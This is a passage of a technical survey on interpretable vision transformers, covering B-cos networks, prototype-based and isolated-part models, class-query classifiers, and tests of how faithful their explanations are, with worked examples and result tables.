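Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, built ViTs from the B-cos transformation, which replaces the ordinary weighted sum inside a layer. For an input vector $\mathbf{a}$ and a weight vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ of length one, it is

$$\text{B-cos}(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{w}) = |\cos(\mathbf{a},\hat{\mathbf{w}})|^{B-1}\;\hat{\mathbf{w}}^\top\mathbf{a} .$$

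The second factor is the ordinary weighted sum. The first shrinks it when the input and the weights point in different directions, and a larger exponent $B$ shrinks it more. With $B=2$ and weights (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) gives 5, the same as an ordinary unit. The input (5, 0) has the same length but gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 3. The output never exceeds the length of the input and equals it only when the input and the weights align. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) explain in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that larger weights don't raise a unit's output, so training has to turn the weights towards patterns in the images.

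For a given input, a B-cos layer is a multiplication by a matrix whose rows are the weight vectors, each shrunk by its cosine. Several such layers in a row collapse into one matrix:

$$\mathbf{y}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_L(\mathbf{a}_L)\cdots\mathbf{W}_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad y_k = \sum_i W_{ki}(\mathbf{x})\,x_i .$$

The term $W_{ki}(\mathbf{x})\,x_i$ is the contribution of input value $i$ to the score of class $k$, and the terms add up exactly to that score. Ordinary layers also add a constant, called a bias, which B-cos networks leave out because it cannot be attributed to any pixel.

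To carry this through a whole ViT, Böhle and colleagues changed each component:

1. A convolutional network made of B-cos layers turns the image into tokens.
2. The attention weights come from normalized tokens as usual, but the values and the projection that joins the heads are B-cos layers that take unnormalized tokens.
3. Each MLP has two B-cos layers and no GELU or layer normalization. Every unit outputs the larger of two B-cos results.
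4. Each head has a learned table of position weights that multiplies its attention weights. The network adds no position vectors to the tokens, because its layers would then have to associate content with specific positions, which could make it generalize less well.
5. The network averages the final tokens and applies a B-cos classifier.

The resulting map traces the output back to the pixels through every layer, so mixing between tokens does not misplace the credit. However, the attention weights enter $\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x})$ as fixed numbers, so, as in CP-LRP, a patch gets credit for the content it passes on but not for attracting attention.

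### What the exact sum means

It is a weak guarantee that the contributions add up exactly to the output. This also holds for a ReLU network without biases when the gradient multiplied by the input serves as the contribution map, and those maps are noisy. In a B-cos network, a pixel gets a large contribution mainly because the weights resemble the pattern it belongs to. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to graph neural networks, also distinguishes exact addition from the meaning that this alignment adds.

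The contributions also do not predict how the score changes when part of the image is removed, because $\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x})$ changes with the image. In the example with weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4), the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to zero leaves an output of 1.08, so the score falls by 3.92 instead of 3.2. Setting the first to zero lowers it by 2.44 instead of 1.8. The contributions sum exactly to the score for the original image, but measuring how much the prediction depends on a region still requires a removal test.

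Böhle and colleagues ran a localization test and a removal test on ImageNet classes. In the localization test, they combined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. The built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best of the other methods on the same networks. Rollout gives the same map for every class, so its score must average 25% over the four classes, which means the built-in maps put roughly 60% of their positive evidence on the right photograph. None of the other class-specific methods, which included Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on attention, beat rollout. In the removal test, they set up to a quarter of the pixels to zero in the order given by each map. The area between the two removal curves was about twice as large for the built-in maps as for rollout.

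Both comparisons used B-cos ViTs for the other methods too, so they show that the built-in map is the best choice for those networks, but not how much easier a B-cos ViT is to explain than an ordinary one.

### Accuracy and the conversion of trained models

In the 2023 experiments, B-cos ViTs were at least as accurate as ordinary ViTs in almost every configuration. Both kinds were built on a frozen convolutional network, and Böhle and colleagues caution that a ViT's accuracy depends heavily on its training schedule. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on accuracy more clearly because it compares ordinary ViTs with both B-cos ViTs trained from scratch and ordinary ViTs converted to B-cos.

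Conversion works because an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases. Arya and colleagues first extend the three colour channels to six by adding the complements $1-r$, $1-g$ and $1-b$, which lets them draw the rows of $\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x})$ in colour. They split each weight of the first layer into two halves of opposite sign, so the output stays the same. They then set $B$ to 2, delete the biases and fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, had a grid score of 87.6 without biases and 47.2 with them, while accuracy was almost equal.

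These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Training from scratch lowers a small model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points and a large one's by less than a point, and conversion removes most of the loss. The two smallest converted models matched the accuracy of their from-scratch versions after 10 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 90.

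But these ordinary ViTs are weak by current standards. Ghiasi and colleagues worked with a ViT-B/16 that reached 84.2%. When Arya and colleagues converted a ResNet-50 trained with a better recipe, its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%, while the version trained with the older recipe gained 0.4 points. A strong ViT may therefore lose more accuracy in conversion than the table suggests. The comparison by Arya and colleagues with methods such as Grad-CAM also covers only two convolutional networks.

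*B-cos LM* (2025) applies B-cos conversion to language models. Arya and colleagues applied it to the version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50, not a ViT. They trained the converted encoder to reproduce the original's image embeddings. Its accuracy without task-specific training was closer to the original's than that of a linear mapping from a B-cos ResNet-50 to CLIP's embeddings.

The exact map for the match between an image and a text was spread over much of the picture. To sharpen it, Arya and colleagues averaged the last layer's value vectors, weighting each by its similarity to the text raised to a high power, and explained that average instead. The new map localized objects much better, but it is exact for the weighted average, which CLIP does not use to compute its match score. CLIP Surgery similarly explains a changed computation.

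### Prototype models

A prototype model classifies a bird by comparing regions of the photograph with parts it has learned from training images. ProtoPNet, a design from 2019 for convolutional networks, set the pattern. With $\mathbf{z}_i$ for the feature vector at position $i$, $\mathbf{p}_m$ for the learned vector of prototype $m$ and $\omega_{cm}$ for the weight that connects it to class $c$, the score has the form

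$$y^c = \sum_m \omega_{cm}\,\max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{p}_m) .$$

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduced ProtoViT, whose explanations list the prototypes that contributed most, the position where each matched best, and the training patch each stands for. One example in the paper is a barn swallow, for which the model's second choice was a tree swallow. The paper reports higher accuracy for ProtoViT than for the ordinary ViTs it builds on.

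The sum over prototypes is exact, but it is computed from tokens, and a late token in a ViT already contains information from the whole image. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *ProtoPFormer* that ProtoPNet's prototypes often respond to the background when the backbone is a ViT. They added a training signal that focuses prototypes on parts of the object. ProtoViT restricts each prototype to neighbouring tokens. These changes improve where the match falls on the image, but the matched token's content may still come from elsewhere.

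Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this for parts of the same object. They averaged the tokens on a bird's head, trained a linear classifier on the average to recognize attributes of every part, and did the same for the wings. A part's specificity is the accuracy from the right part's tokens minus the accuracy from the wrong part's. With DINOv3, a ViT trained without labels, the head tokens predicted wing attributes almost as well as the wing tokens did.

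A small gap could also arise without leakage, since a species with a black head may usually have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared it with the gap when the network processes each part separately, so that no information can leak between parts. They conclude that leakage is widespread in pretrained ViTs and makes explanations based on attention to parts unfaithful.

### Testing and isolating the parts

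Leaked information matters only if the classifier uses it. To find out, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, took trained part-based classifiers and encoded each explained region alone, with all other patch tokens removed. They also measured how much a region's evidence changed when they blanked out all the other regions, and how much of it remained when they blanked out the region itself. The scores are percentages on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species:

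| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, regions encoded alone | After retraining that way | Evidence changed without the other regions | Evidence left without the region itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a ViT | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
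| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

PDiscoFormer learns a fixed set of parts, and SOP already encodes groups of features separately. The large losses support the token-mixing objection, but the second column of scores overstates them. Covert and colleagues found that a ViT trained on whole images performs poorly when given only a few patches, whatever they contain, and retraining recovered nearly all of PDiscoFormer's accuracy. ProtoViT fell to near chance partly because of the regions it chose, and it reached 44.8% with the parts that Tomczyk and colleagues discovered.

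Leakage alone does not easily explain ProtoViT's last two scores. If the evidence came mostly from elsewhere in the image, blanking out the other regions should change the similarity score by far more than 9.8%. The same evidence may be both inside and outside the region, or that score may be high even for a blank patch.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested models that compete with their own design, and some of these may not have been trained suitably. PDiscoFormer, for example, scored 50.6% on a dataset of aircraft types but 84.7% after retraining with isolated parts, even though isolating parts only removes information. The ranking of the competing models is therefore less certain than the finding that most of them rely on information from outside the marked region.

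Their own model, IsoPartFormer, removes the mixing instead of supervising it. It divides the object into six parts without using part annotations. Each part goes through the ViT alone, with its own class and register tokens and with positions measured from the part's centre. Each pair of parts also goes through the last few blocks together, which brings back some of what attention used to share. The score adds a term for each part and each pair:

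$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(\mathbf{f}_k,\mathbf{P}_{ck})-1\big) + \frac{s'}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(u,v)}\big(\cos(\mathbf{f}_{uv},\mathbf{Q}_{c,uv})-1\big),$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the vector for a part or pair, $\mathbf{P}$ and $\mathbf{Q}$ are the class's prototypes, $w_k$ is the part's share of the object's area, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. No term can be positive, so a perfect match contributes zero and a poor one subtracts from the score. The explanation therefore shows how much better each term is for the predicted class than for the next three classes on average. If the head's term is −2 for the predicted class and averages −4 for the others, it contributes +2.

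The version with a ViT-B backbone reached 90.7% on the birds, compared with 92.2% for the same model with full attention. On the aircraft it reached 90.3%, compared with 93.5%. These gaps are the clearest measure of how much isolation lowers accuracy, because only the attention differs. A B-cos ViT scored 75.1% on the birds and 59.2% on the aircraft, but each model kept its own pretrained backbone, so that difference reflects both design and pretraining.

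Tomczyk and colleagues removed one part at a time from 200 bird photographs and compared each part's stated contribution with the actual effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other models. In their ablation, it was 0.90 for IsoPartFormer.

The guarantee has limits even here. Tokens still mix freely within a part, so the explanation can't be finer than the six parts and their pairs. The division into parts depends on features of the whole image, so a part's outline can carry information from outside it, as the shape of a masked area did in Covert and colleagues' retraining test. The weight $w_k$ also depends on the size of the other parts.

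### Class queries, prompts and concepts

The third group keeps an ordinary pretrained ViT and changes how it classifies. *ComFe* (2024) describes INTR as adding a transformer decoder with one learned query per class, which gathers information from the patch tokens through cross-attention. Prompt-CAM gets a similar effect with class-specific prompts, extra learned tokens in the ViT's own sequence. Each class has its own row of attention weights, so the map is class-specific without using gradients.

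Whether these weights are the explanation depends on what follows them. Consider the simplest version, with one attention head, no further layers and a single scoring vector $\mathbf{u}$ for all classes:

$$y^c = \mathbf{u}\cdot\sum_i A_{ci}\,\mathbf{v}_i = \sum_i A_{ci}\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i) .$$

The factor $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ is the same for every class, so all differences between class scores come from the attention weights. The attention map still doesn't show how much each patch contributes to the score, because that also depends on the patch's value vector, which the map leaves out, as raw attention maps do. The weights also add up to one for every class, so the map for a class that isn't in the image has as much total attention as the map for the correct class.

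The simple formula no longer holds exactly for a full decoder, because it has several layers, residual connections and MLPs. The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output therefore applies to these models too, and a removal test is the way to settle it for a particular model. The token-mixing objection also applies, because the queries draw on tokens from an ordinary backbone.

Using one query per class also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. On ImageNet, INTR's decoder would need 1,000 queries. ComFe uses five queries regardless of the number of classes. Each query produces a vector that summarizes part of the image, and the model explains its output by how similar these vectors are to learned class prototypes, so it is partly a prototype model.

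Concept Transformer uses cross-attention between the image tokens and learned vectors for concepts chosen by people, according to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). A user can then see the evidence as named concepts, such as "black bill", as well as locations in the image. Words are easier to understand than a bright region, but they may mislead because, as Aniraj and colleagues point out, features from outside the bill can heavily influence a prediction that a bird has a black bill.

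Their remedy applies to models that predict such attributes from parts. A first stage finds the parts, and a second processes each one separately, so the bill's vector depends only on the pixels assigned to the bill. The model then scores each part for each attribute and averages the scores using softmax weights, which favour the highest. If the bill scores 2 for "black bill" and the wing scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the attribute's score is 1.76, all of it from the bill. The masks have to be strict, because soft masks let weak signals pass between parts.

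### Whether people can predict the model

An exact breakdown is useful to a person only if it helps them anticipate the model. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 33 participants and bird photographs. Participants tried to pick the true species from four candidates and to predict the model's decision:

| Explanation | True species picked (%) | Model's decision predicted (%) |
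|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 |

IsoPartFormer, whose terms add up exactly from isolated parts, did best, but participants predicted its decision only about half the time. All the percentages match fractions of 99, which suggests three answers per person and method. IsoPartFormer's lead over ProtoViT in predicted decisions would then be five answers, too few to show which is better. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only with PDiscoFormer. Participants who saw PDiscoFormer's explanations were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

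The four explanations belong to models that differ in accuracy, which also affects the result. Anyone who can recognize the bird can more easily predict a model that is usually right, even without an explanation. A study could separate the two effects by also showing some participants the photograph alone.
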